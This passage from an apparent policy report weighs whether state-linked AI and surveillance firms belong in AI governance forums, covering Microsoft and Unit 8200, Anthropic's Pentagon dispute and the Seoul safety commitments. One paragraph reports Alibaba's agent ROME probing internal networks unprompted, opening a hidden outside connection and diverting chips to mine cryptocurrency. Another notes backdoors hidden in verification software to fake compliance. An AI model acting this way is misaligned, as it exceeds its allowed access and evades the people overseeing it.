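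OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board in June 2024, four months after he stepped down as head of the NSA. He also joined the board's safety and security committee, which reviews the company's safety decisions and so can see information that outsiders cannot. Unlike G42's chairman, he no longer held a government post, and a career in intelligence is better evidence of skill than of continuing loyalty. But a Western forum would probably question a Chinese developer that gave a similar seat to a recently retired intelligence chief.

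In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon, which runs the NSA, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. For Google at least, the money was too small a part of its income to make it depend much on the Pentagon.

Darktrace has the weakest of these ties. Mathematicians and former officers of the British agencies MI5 and GCHQ founded the cybersecurity company in Cambridge, England, in 2013, and an American private-equity firm bought it in 2024. Its software learns what normal traffic looks like inside a client's network and flags anything unusual. Clients must trust Darktrace with a detailed view of their systems, so its founders' background deserves more attention than it would at a company that only published research.

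### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 three news organisations reported that Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the NSA, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store intercepted phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* (Abraham, 2025) is based on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked company documents that the Guardian obtained.

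According to the report, the unit had more recordings than military servers could hold. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit so it could use the cloud from its own bases. Some of the engineers had served in Unit 8200, which made the work "much easier", one intelligence source said. Several sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

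The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, enough for about 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of Israeli army units buy cloud services from Microsoft, and the documents did not show how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza and that the recordings were often a basis for arrests in the West Bank. The evidence for these uses is weaker than the evidence for the storage because it comes only from anonymous sources. Microsoft said it had not known that anyone was using its products to spy on civilians.

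Microsoft reviewed its work for the Israeli military by interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents. In May 2025, it reported finding no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service (Microsoft, 2025). The company acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines.

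After the August report made more precise allegations, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate them. The investigators read Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft said that would violate the customer's privacy.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence for "elements of" the Guardian's reporting. The evidence concerned the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions held by one unit of the ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services.

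Smith did not name the unit or say outright that it had broken the rules. The Guardian article *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that Microsoft was more explicit with officials in Israel, telling them that Unit 8200 had broken its terms by keeping the surveillance data in Azure.

Microsoft cut off only some of its services to the ministry. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that the company still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation. It also cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud provider, so the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft. Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International and other groups asked the company to suspend any other work that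 contributed to abuses by the Israeli military or government.

Microsoft has never publicly established what the recordings contained, because nobody opened the files. This limit also matters for G42, an Emirati company whose contract with Microsoft reportedly bans surveillance. Microsoft missed what Unit 8200 was reportedly doing until journalists found sources outside Microsoft, and it would probably need similar help to detect a breach by G42.

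Microsoft's staff in Israel may also have known more than headquarters did. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in 2026 after the company examined whether its Israeli business had been open enough about the ministry's use of its systems, according to a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026). The Decoder also cites a Guardian report that investigators asked whether Israeli employees felt torn between Microsoft and the military. Microsoft's summary does not mention Haimovich's departure.

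In the summary, Microsoft promised a review of how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. An employee with a clearance may learn something about a customer's work that local secrecy law forbids them to tell their managers abroad. Microsoft also promised stricter checks before it signs national-security contracts, and it opened a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously.

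### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

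NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who should set the limits. Anthropic wanted them in the contract, while the government thought the law was sufficient and that a supplier should not add its own limits. President Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy.

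On 27 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly ordered his department to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label lets the government exclude suppliers that might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The Pentagon notified Anthropic on 4 March, cancelled its contracts and began removing Claude from its systems, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon was still requiring it to provide Claude for up to six months.

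Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Hegseth had used two different laws.

| | General procurement law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | Military procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal appeals court in Washington | Federal district court in northern California |
| While the case continued | Judges left the label in force (April) | Judge suspended the label (March) |
| Decision | Label upheld by two votes to one (25 September) | Label struck down (August) |

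#### The disagreement between the judges

The Washington case depended on what counts as a supply-chain risk. The law covers a supplier that might "otherwise manipulate" a product, which the majority took to include arranging or controlling how the product works, even openly and with good motives. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But Anthropic admitted that it built restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse a task the military considered lawful and necessary.

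That fear is understandable, because a commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work, and an AI supplier can change how its product behaves in ways that a truck maker cannot. But the Pentagon could deal with the problem by buying from another company, without calling the supplier a security risk.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not treat a contractor as a risk for honestly and openly enforcing its restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic similarly argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Technology trade groups supported Anthropic. In an April brief, TechNet (2026) and its partners argued that officials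 may not use national security as a pretext in a dispute over contract terms.

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no clear basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own model, ABC News reported. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions because it was applying a different law, which did not require a bad motive on Anthropic's part. But it rejected the company's claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against it for its views, so the two courts disagreed about more than the wording of the laws.

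#### The state of the case

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it. The evidence for this prediction is thin, since it consists of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

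For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The September ruling does not bar Anthropic from selling to the rest of the federal government.

### How far these firms differ from Chinese and Emirati ones

The Western firms differ clearly in ownership from G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. They differ less clearly from Zhipu, because nobody has published the size of the Chinese state's stakes in it. A government can also direct a company it does not own. After the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, Anthropic needed official permission to release Mythos 5 even to American partners. If the test is whether a state can significantly direct or compel a firm, an American developer of powerful models may now meet it.

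The Pentagon dispute shows that an American company can publicly refuse its military's demands and stay in business. The cases examined here include no similar public refusal by a Chinese developer, and a Chinese company that obstructs intelligence work risks having its staff detained. But refusing was expensive for Anthropic, which told the court that the label threatened contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. As a result, some other suppliers may accept terms they would otherwise have resisted.

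Anthropic was also refusing a contract term rather than a legal order, so its dispute is weak evidence of how an American company would respond to a secret demand under a surveillance law such as section 702. Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's June order the same day. Microsoft's case is no stronger as evidence, because the customer it cut off was a foreign ministry, and an American company would find it much harder to refuse the NSA.

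American companies can sue their government, whereas China's intelligence law gives companies no comparable way to challenge a demand. Anthropic won one case against the defence secretary, and a single judge's vote decided the other. Former judges, retired military officers and employees of its competitors filed briefs supporting it. But the Washington judges deferred heavily to the government. When they refused to suspend the label in April, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of interfering with the military during a conflict.

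The courts have so far been less useful to the people under surveillance. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a complaint against Microsoft with Ireland's data-protection regulator over the Palestinian recordings, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' conduct. The regulator has jurisdiction because Microsoft's European headquarters are in Ireland. The complaint's allegation that the data processing facilitated war crimes remains unproven. Palestinians may have this legal route only because of where Microsoft does business in Europe, and another cloud provider might keep the same recordings somewhere with weaker privacy laws.

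Press scrutiny made the clearest difference in the Microsoft case. The company's first review found no breach, and Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get under its own privacy rules. EFF, the digital-rights group, credited employees and campaigners as well as journalists, and saw the outcome as showing that accountability is possible, even if incomplete. Accountability was also slow, as nearly four years passed between Nadella's meeting with Sariel and the first report about the stored calls.

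Journalists have exposed firms in other countries too, including DarkMatter. But those reports relied heavily on American former employees and officials who could speak to an American newspaper. An engineer in Beijing or Abu Dhabi who revealed something similar would take a much greater personal risk. A lack of reports about a Chinese company is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct than a lack of reports about an American one.

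The Western firms have also been implicated in surveillance. The evidence that Microsoft hosted data for Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, is stronger than the public evidence that G42 used ToTok to spy, because it includes leaked internal documents and Microsoft has confirmed part of the account. Microsoft says it did not know what Unit 8200 was storing, and nobody has shown that Microsoft listened to the calls in that data. In 2013, documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden listed Microsoft and Google among the companies from which the agency collected users' communications. That programme had a legal basis and court oversight, unlike Project Raven's hacking of Americans.

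The claim that these firms differ in kind is therefore strongest on their ability to resist a government openly and much weaker on their past involvement in surveillance.

### The view from a foreign government

An official in Beijing could accept every difference described so far and still distrust an American company. The official worries that the NSA will read Chinese data, and most protections in American law and politics, including court review under section 702, exist for Americans. A free press may expose an intelligence operation, but usually after the service has what it wanted.

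Anthropic, for example, gave up its Pentagon contracts because it insisted on a ban on mass surveillance of Americans. As Anthropic described the dispute, it was not seeking a similar ban for Chinese, Brazilian or German citizens. The company may have been sincere in defending this limit, but the limit does nothing for someone in Shanghai.

Microsoft president Brad Smith says the company has refused to provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in every country for more than two decades. Foreign customers would have good reason to be reassured if Microsoft applied this rule to the US government as it did to Israel's, but there is no public case of it doing so. Microsoft also does not look at customers' files, to protect their privacy, so a US agency that stored foreigners' calls on Azure would be as hard to catch as Israel's Unit 8200 was.

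Western officials can fairly answer that their system at least leaves public evidence. Anyone in Beijing can read the judges' opinions in Anthropic's case and Microsoft's account of its investigation, while foreigners have to rely on leaks and fragments to learn how China's Ministry of State Security uses the software flaws reported to it. This evidence gives a foreign government a better chance of discovering misconduct by an American company and protesting, but it does not make the company any more able to refuse a lawful secret order aimed at that government's citizens.

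The complaint of a double standard is strongest when a forum judges firms by nationality or a general reputation for openness. DigitalTrust made a version of this complaint to Mozilla in 2019. A forum could respond by asking American, British and Israeli firms the same questions it asks Chinese and Emirati ones: who can give the company orders, which security agencies it supplies, and what it would do with a confidential report if its government asked for it. Some Western firms would have better answers than G42 or Zhipu, particularly on ownership. An American or Chinese company under a secret order might not be free to answer the last question honestly.

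## The case for and against admitting such firms to AI governance forums

A forum that asks every company the same questions about its security ties must still decide what to do when a company's answers raise concerns. It can turn the company away, as Mozilla did with DarkMatter, or admit it in the hope of learning from it and improving its conduct. British politicians argued over a similar choice in 2023, when their government invited China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.

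The record since then does not strongly support either side. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, but independent reviewers rate its safety work about the same as that of a Chinese rival that did not sign. However, nobody has shown that signing gave a state-linked firm any secrets or control over the rules.

### The dispute over Bletchley

The best-known objector was Liz Truss, who had been prime minister for a few weeks in 2022. The Independent reported that she wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, saying she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation and asking him to cancel it. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and had already used technology to oppress millions of people, and that "no reasonable person" would expect China to keep to anything agreed at the summit.

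Truss also cited Britain's 2020 decision to remove Huawei equipment from its 5G networks, and said the same concerns should have settled the question of invitations, according to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*. The comparison is weak because a hostile maker of network equipment might be able to intercept the calls and data it carries or shut the network down, while a summit delegate learns only what other delegates choose to say.

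The invitation to China was awkwardly timed, because police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. LBC's *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023) reported that the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, defended the invitation by saying that China was one of the leading nations in AI. PoliticsHome reported that Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, wrote that the conversation had to include "some countries with whom we have profound differences". *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, noted that some of the criticism came from Sunak's own party.

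Sunak answered the critics on the summit's last day, saying in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that a serious strategy had to begin with "engaging all the world's leading AI powers". He pointed out that every country present, including China and the United States, had signed a joint statement on the risks of AI. This was a good reply to people who had said that agreement with China was impossible, but it did not answer Truss's doubt about compliance, because a statement about the nature of the risks contained very few commitments that China could break.

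*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, reports that China did not sign the declaration at the next summit, in Seoul, but signed the one in Paris in 2025. The Chinese firm Zhipu still joined the company pledges in Seoul. Deciding whether to admit a government therefore does not settle whether to admit its companies.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of attendees at Bletchley, includes Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. It also includes Palantir, Darktrace and the German defence company Helsing, and lists Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute under "academia and civil society". Huawei, Zhipu and G42 are not on it. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 industry bodies were American.

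Tencent's security tie was arguably the most relevant to a safety forum, because The Wire China later named it among the companies that supply information about software flaws to the Ministry of State Security's database. Truss's complaint was about the Chinese government as a whole, so acting on it would have excluded Chinese scientists who worry about AI risks along with Tencent, and would not have affected Palantir.

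### The argument for exclusion

The case against admitting a state-linked firm combines three claims:

1. Membership gives the firm legitimacy.
2. The firm helps a state to repress people or to spy.
3. Once inside, the firm can steer the rules or collect information for its government.

If all three are true, the forum makes a harmful company more respectable and gets worse rules in return.

The claim about legitimacy is plausible, since Zhipu can cite its signature on the Seoul pledge when it seeks government customers abroad. But a public promise also lets critics hold a company to account. They can say Zhipu broke its promise by not publishing a safety framework, a criticism that doesn't apply to Alibaba or DeepSeek, which also have no framework but never made the pledge.

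The legitimacy a firm gains by signing safety commitments is most useful to it when nobody checks what it does afterwards. METR keeps a public list of signatories that have yet to publish a framework. The governments that organised the commitments could add this information next to each company's name on their own page, so that a buyer in another country would see both that a firm had signed and that it had not published a framework.

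The evidence for repression or spying varies a great deal between firms. It includes sworn admissions by former DarkMatter managers, a formal but general accusation against Hikvision, and an anonymous official's claims about DeepSeek. Even where the evidence is good, exclusion may not reduce the harm, because a camera maker that cannot attend a summit can still sell cameras to the police. Mozilla's refusal, by contrast, denied DarkMatter a power that the company could have used for spying.

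A rule against helping spies would also cover far more firms than its supporters might want. In June 2025 Anthropic launched versions of Claude for American national-security customers to use for tasks including intelligence analysis, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had gradually dropped earlier bans on military work. A forum that wants to exclude Hikvision but keep Anthropic needs a narrower rule, such as one against helping the police track people because of their religion or politics. Such a rule would be easier to defend than one based on nationality, but the forum would have to gather evidence about each firm.

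The claim that these firms steer forums in their own favor has some support from the technical committees, where Dahua and ZTE proposed surveillance standards that suited their products. The evidence is weaker for summits and voluntary pledges. Zhipu and G42 agreed to the Seoul commitments, but these closely follow an approach that Western developers had already adopted.

The industry already keeps its more sensitive exchanges separate from the summits, so such firms have less information to collect there. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) notes that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have agreed to share information about risks and safety through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. All six companies are American, and signing the Seoul commitments did not bring Zhipu or G42 into that exchange. Guarding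 groups like this one can address most of the concern about leaks without excluding such firms from the summits.

### The argument for admission

Sunak and Cleverly started from the claim that these countries and their companies build powerful AI. That is true of the leading Chinese developers. Three of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index were Chinese, and the institute chose companies mainly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard. One of the three, DeepSeek, had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued research. The claim is a much weaker reason to admit a surveillance company such as Hikvision, whose models are not near the frontier.

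Supporters of admission also argue that rules that exclude a capable developer don't address the risks from its systems. They have in mind incidents like one at Alibaba, where an AI agent called ROME began probing the company's internal networks during a routine training run, without being instructed to. It opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. The research team did not notice the activity, which was detected by Alibaba's firewall, according to the Future of Life Institute. An agent that escaped in this way could cause damage in any country, whether or not Alibaba took part in a summit.

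A Chinese firm left out of a foreign forum is still regulated at home. Since 2023, Chinese law has required companies to register many public chatbots and pass a security assessment before releasing them. A national standard from April 2025 covers 31 kinds of risk. Zhang and colleagues found that these rules focus mainly on harmful content and ordinary security problems, and much less on catastrophic risks. An international forum could help fill that gap if the firms keep the promises they make there.

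Ideas can also cross borders without a firm joining a forum. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, published a model framework for Chinese developers. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that a model must not cross, including for biological threats and loss of control. This approach is close to that of the Seoul text. Concordia had attended the Bletchley summit, so contact may have helped, but the two organizations could also have read the Western frameworks online.

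The last argument for admission is that outsiders learn about a firm through contact with it. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey provides limited evidence on this. Five of the nine companies answered its questions, and all five had signed the Seoul commitments. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed and did not reply. But Mistral and xAI did not reply either, although they had signed, and a company that is already more open may be more likely both to sign a pledge and to answer a survey.

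Some of the most useful knowledge about Chinese developers came without direct contact with them. Outsiders know about ROME because Alibaba's researchers described it in a paper, and the US government could test Zhipu's GLM-5.2 because anyone can download it. Contact is more useful for learning what papers and models can't show, such as who inside a company can stop a release and what the company must report to the state. Zhipu's survey answers covered some of this, but they are unconfirmed.

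### Whether signing changed anything

The Seoul commitments are the best available test of whether membership changes conduct, because every signatory agreed to produce a safety framework by the same date. Twenty companies had signed by 2025, and twelve had published a framework by December of that year. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

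| Home country | Published a framework (score) | Had not published one |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Amazon (18%), Microsoft (18%), Nvidia (16%), xAI (16%), Magic (11%) | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 (24%) | Technology Innovation Institute |
| South Korea | Naver (10%) | Samsung |
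| Canada | Cohere (8%) | None |
| France | None | Mistral |

IBM had published a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung had published a document covering only AI that runs on its devices. METR did not count either as a full framework.

Ties to a security service do not explain which companies kept the promise to publish a framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which all had Pentagon contracts, published frameworks, and so did G42, whose chairman is a national security adviser. Inflection AI and Mistral did not, although neither has figured in the disputes over spying. A company's home country is a better guide, since none of the three Chinese signatories had published one, but three companies are too few to show why.

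#### G42's high score

G42 came third in the study, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. This score should be treated with caution because SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had also helped to write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every mark, so readers can check them, but G42 should still be expected to score well after receiving that help.

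The study also measures what a framework promises rather than how well the promised arrangements work. G42 scored 38 percent for governance, second only to Anthropic, although all the named members of G42's governance board work for the company. Outside checks would show more about how well such arrangements work, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) names G42 and Anthropic as the most notable companies that have promised to commission them.

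G42 provides the best evidence that joining a forum can change a state-linked firm's behavior. It published its safety framework in February 2025, just before the deadline in the Seoul pledge. But it was also trying to win American trust and obtain American chips at the time, so it might have published one without the pledge.

#### Zhipu and Alibaba compared

Zhipu signed and Alibaba did not, so the two Chinese companies allow a rough comparison. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers scored Zhipu 0.88 out of 4.3 and Alibaba's cloud business 0.87. Both received a D- for their safety frameworks, a rating that the institute said largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. The comparison shows no visible effect from Zhipu's two years as a signatory.

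Other Chinese developers have been no more open. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey that found only three of thirteen had published their risk test results. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but did not release the findings.

#### Law as a stronger reason

Signing may have changed less in the West than the table suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and the pledges drew on them, so the commitments can account for at most nine of the twelve frameworks. Firms may also break their published commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its tests, although its framework committed it to sharing such results.

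Legislators have since made some of these promises compulsory. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Chinese universities, recommend that Chinese regulators impose the same duty. That would give Zhipu a much stronger reason to publish, because the only consequence it has faced for breaking the Seoul pledge is a poor grade.

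### Surveillance and the safety frameworks

People who want to exclude state-linked firms worry mostly about spying and repression, but the safety frameworks deal with other dangers. Most of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined cover two to four kinds of risk. The usual ones are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Surveillance is not among them, and G42 sets no threshold for it.

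How companies choose which risks to cover helps explain the gap. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI and Meta include a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Mass surveillance is plausible and can be severe. But police forces watched people long before language models existed, and the harm usually builds up over years, so a company can apply these tests honestly and still leave surveillance out.

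Some companies limit surveillance in documents other than their safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon and Microsoft's terms of service. A forum that checks only for a safety framework will not learn whether a company has such limits.

The Future of Life Institute began to fill the gap in 2026 by adding military use of AI, including surveillance, to its index. The index helps readers compare companies, but it does not bind the companies to anything. The Seoul organisers could ask signatories to state whether they sell surveillance tools to police or intelligence agencies, and on what conditions. Some would refuse, citing secrecy, and a forum could then decide how much to share with them.

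### Forums where governments choose the speakers

A summit host can leave a company off the guest list, and the Linux Foundation vets firms that want to join the Open Secure AI Alliance. The United Nations has less control over who attends, because each member state picks its own delegation. If a government sends an engineer from a surveillance company, other governments can complain, but they cannot easily keep the engineer out.

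The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries took part, including company representatives, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international-law blog EJIL: Talk!. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

UN members look unlikely to agree to bar firms over surveillance. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay told the meeting that AI should rest on international human rights law. The statement from the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan's didn't either, so leaving them out does not always mean opposing a human rights basis for AI, but it suggests that many governments had other priorities. In written submissions before the meeting, governments gave priority to getting help to build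 their own AI capacity, while most other groups gave priority to safety, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a UN press release.

A state-linked firm is therefore more likely to find customers at the UN than to learn secrets. Many of the governments there want cheap access to AI, and Chinese and Emirati companies want to sell it to them. The size of the meeting also limits any one firm's influence. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among all 193 member states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). She urged countries to act together on safeguards without waiting for a global framework (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Smaller groups of countries that did so could set their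 own conditions for membership.

The UN's scientific panel on AI works differently from the Dialogue. Its 40 members, chosen by independent review from more than 2,600 candidates, serve as individuals, not for a government or company. This protects them from formal instructions, but it would not free a Chinese scientist from China's intelligence law. The risk is small as long as the panel's work is to assess evidence and publish the result. Its preliminary report, released a week before the Geneva meeting, warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities.

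Being able to choose members does not ensure that anyone examines their security ties. In the same week, the UN launched a smaller body, the AI for Good Global Commission, to widen access to AI and build trust in it. Its members include executives from Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and ZTE, but nobody from civil society. An open letter protested that states and companies should not shape AI governance alone. The absence of human rights groups matters more than ZTE's membership, because they are among those most likely to ask what ZTE's equipment does.

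#### China's new organisation

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Its members are governments, and its headquarters will be in Shanghai.

Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* has the only full list of members in the press coverage. The list includes Russia, Belarus and Myanmar as well as Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia and South Africa. It does not include the United States, Britain, Japan or the countries of the European Union. G42's home country, the UAE, is also absent, although its government has close trade links with China.

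Accounts of WAICO's purpose differ. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, described it as a push to shape the rules outside the UN system. But the founding agreement promises to uphold the UN Charter, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a Chinese state media report, reports that he called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. Both accounts can be true, since a body can respect the Charter and still compete with the UN for influence.

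If WAICO gives companies a role, a member state that objects to Huawei or Hikvision will probably have little success in a Chinese-led body. Western governments will have no say unless they join. This somewhat supports the argument that firms excluded from one forum will use another.

The timing is evidence against a stronger version of that argument, in which exclusion drives China to set up rival bodies. Admission did not stop China from proposing its own forum, WAICO, more than a year after Zhipu joined the Seoul commitments and only months after China signed the Paris declaration. Exclusion could still make WAICO more influential, because officials in Kenya or Malaysia deciding whether to buy a Chinese system would have fewer other places to hear its maker questioned.

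## Which safety information can be shared with such firms

Members of a forum can admit a state-linked firm without sharing all their safety information with it. They might compare safety policies with Zhipu or G42 but withhold information about unpatched software flaws. Microsoft similarly still warns Chinese security companies about flaws but no longer sends them working attack code.

How much forum members can safely share with these firms depends mainly on what a security service could do with the information. Members can often share even sensitive material in a version that helps the firm's engineers more than it helps a hacker.

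### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of technical safety work rival states, such as the United States and China, could do together. They identified four risks:

1. The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
2. It could improve the rival's AI more than one's own.
3. It could expose sensitive information about something other than AI. A study of how AI might attack a country's digital networks, for instance, may require detailed knowledge of those networks.
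4. It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

They then applied these risks to four areas of work.

| Area | What it involves | Main risks | Suitability for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check claims about an AI system or data centre | Inspectors see too much, or a partner plants a backdoor | Better |
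| Protocols | Written procedures and good practice, such as safety frameworks | A participant bends the rules to suit itself | Better |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers and software for safety research | A partner misuses the computers or tampers with the software | Worse |
| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do and how safe it is | A partner learns how to bring out dangerous abilities | Worse |

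Verification did well because it usually just confirms an existing claim. A method of proving how much computing power a developer used to train a model, for instance, does not make the model better. The parties can also agree in advance what an inspector may see. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector inside a data centre could still notice its security systems, and a partner who helped write the checking software could hide a backdoor in it and use that to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in public and paying outsiders who find faults in it.

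Protocols pose little technical risk, because they mostly record what every party already knows and writing them doesn't require access to a model. The main danger is that governments will turn the drafting into a political contest and the science will suffer.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because people can use it for almost anything. For example, a partner could use chips meant for safety experiments to build a harmful system. General testing software is safer to share because it need not reveal anything about a country's existing infrastructure.

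The most sensitive part of an evaluation is often "elicitation", the techniques testers use to get a model's best performance. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some products now include the instruction. A test of a dangerous ability also gives a developer who wants that ability a score to aim for. Tests for false or biased answers mostly avoid these problems.

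The researchers based this ranking on their own reasoning, since nobody has counted how often each kind of cooperation has led to a leak. They do not advise rivals to avoid the two harder areas. Each area contains safe and dangerous work, so a forum would need to assess each test or document individually.

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, suggests a simpler rule. The United States may do better, it argues, to avoid technical cooperation with China and instead discuss risk-management frameworks, "red lines" for dangerous behaviour, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute. One reason it gives is that safety research can have unexpected uses. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These particularly help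 developers who are short of advanced chips, as Chinese companies are.

RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably make most of the same discoveries eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. Its rule is easy to follow in a meeting, but it seems to exclude verification research, which is technical and which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the safer areas. Their approach is more convincing here because the risk depends on what the information reveals, and some technical information reveals very little.

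### The nuclear-lock precedent

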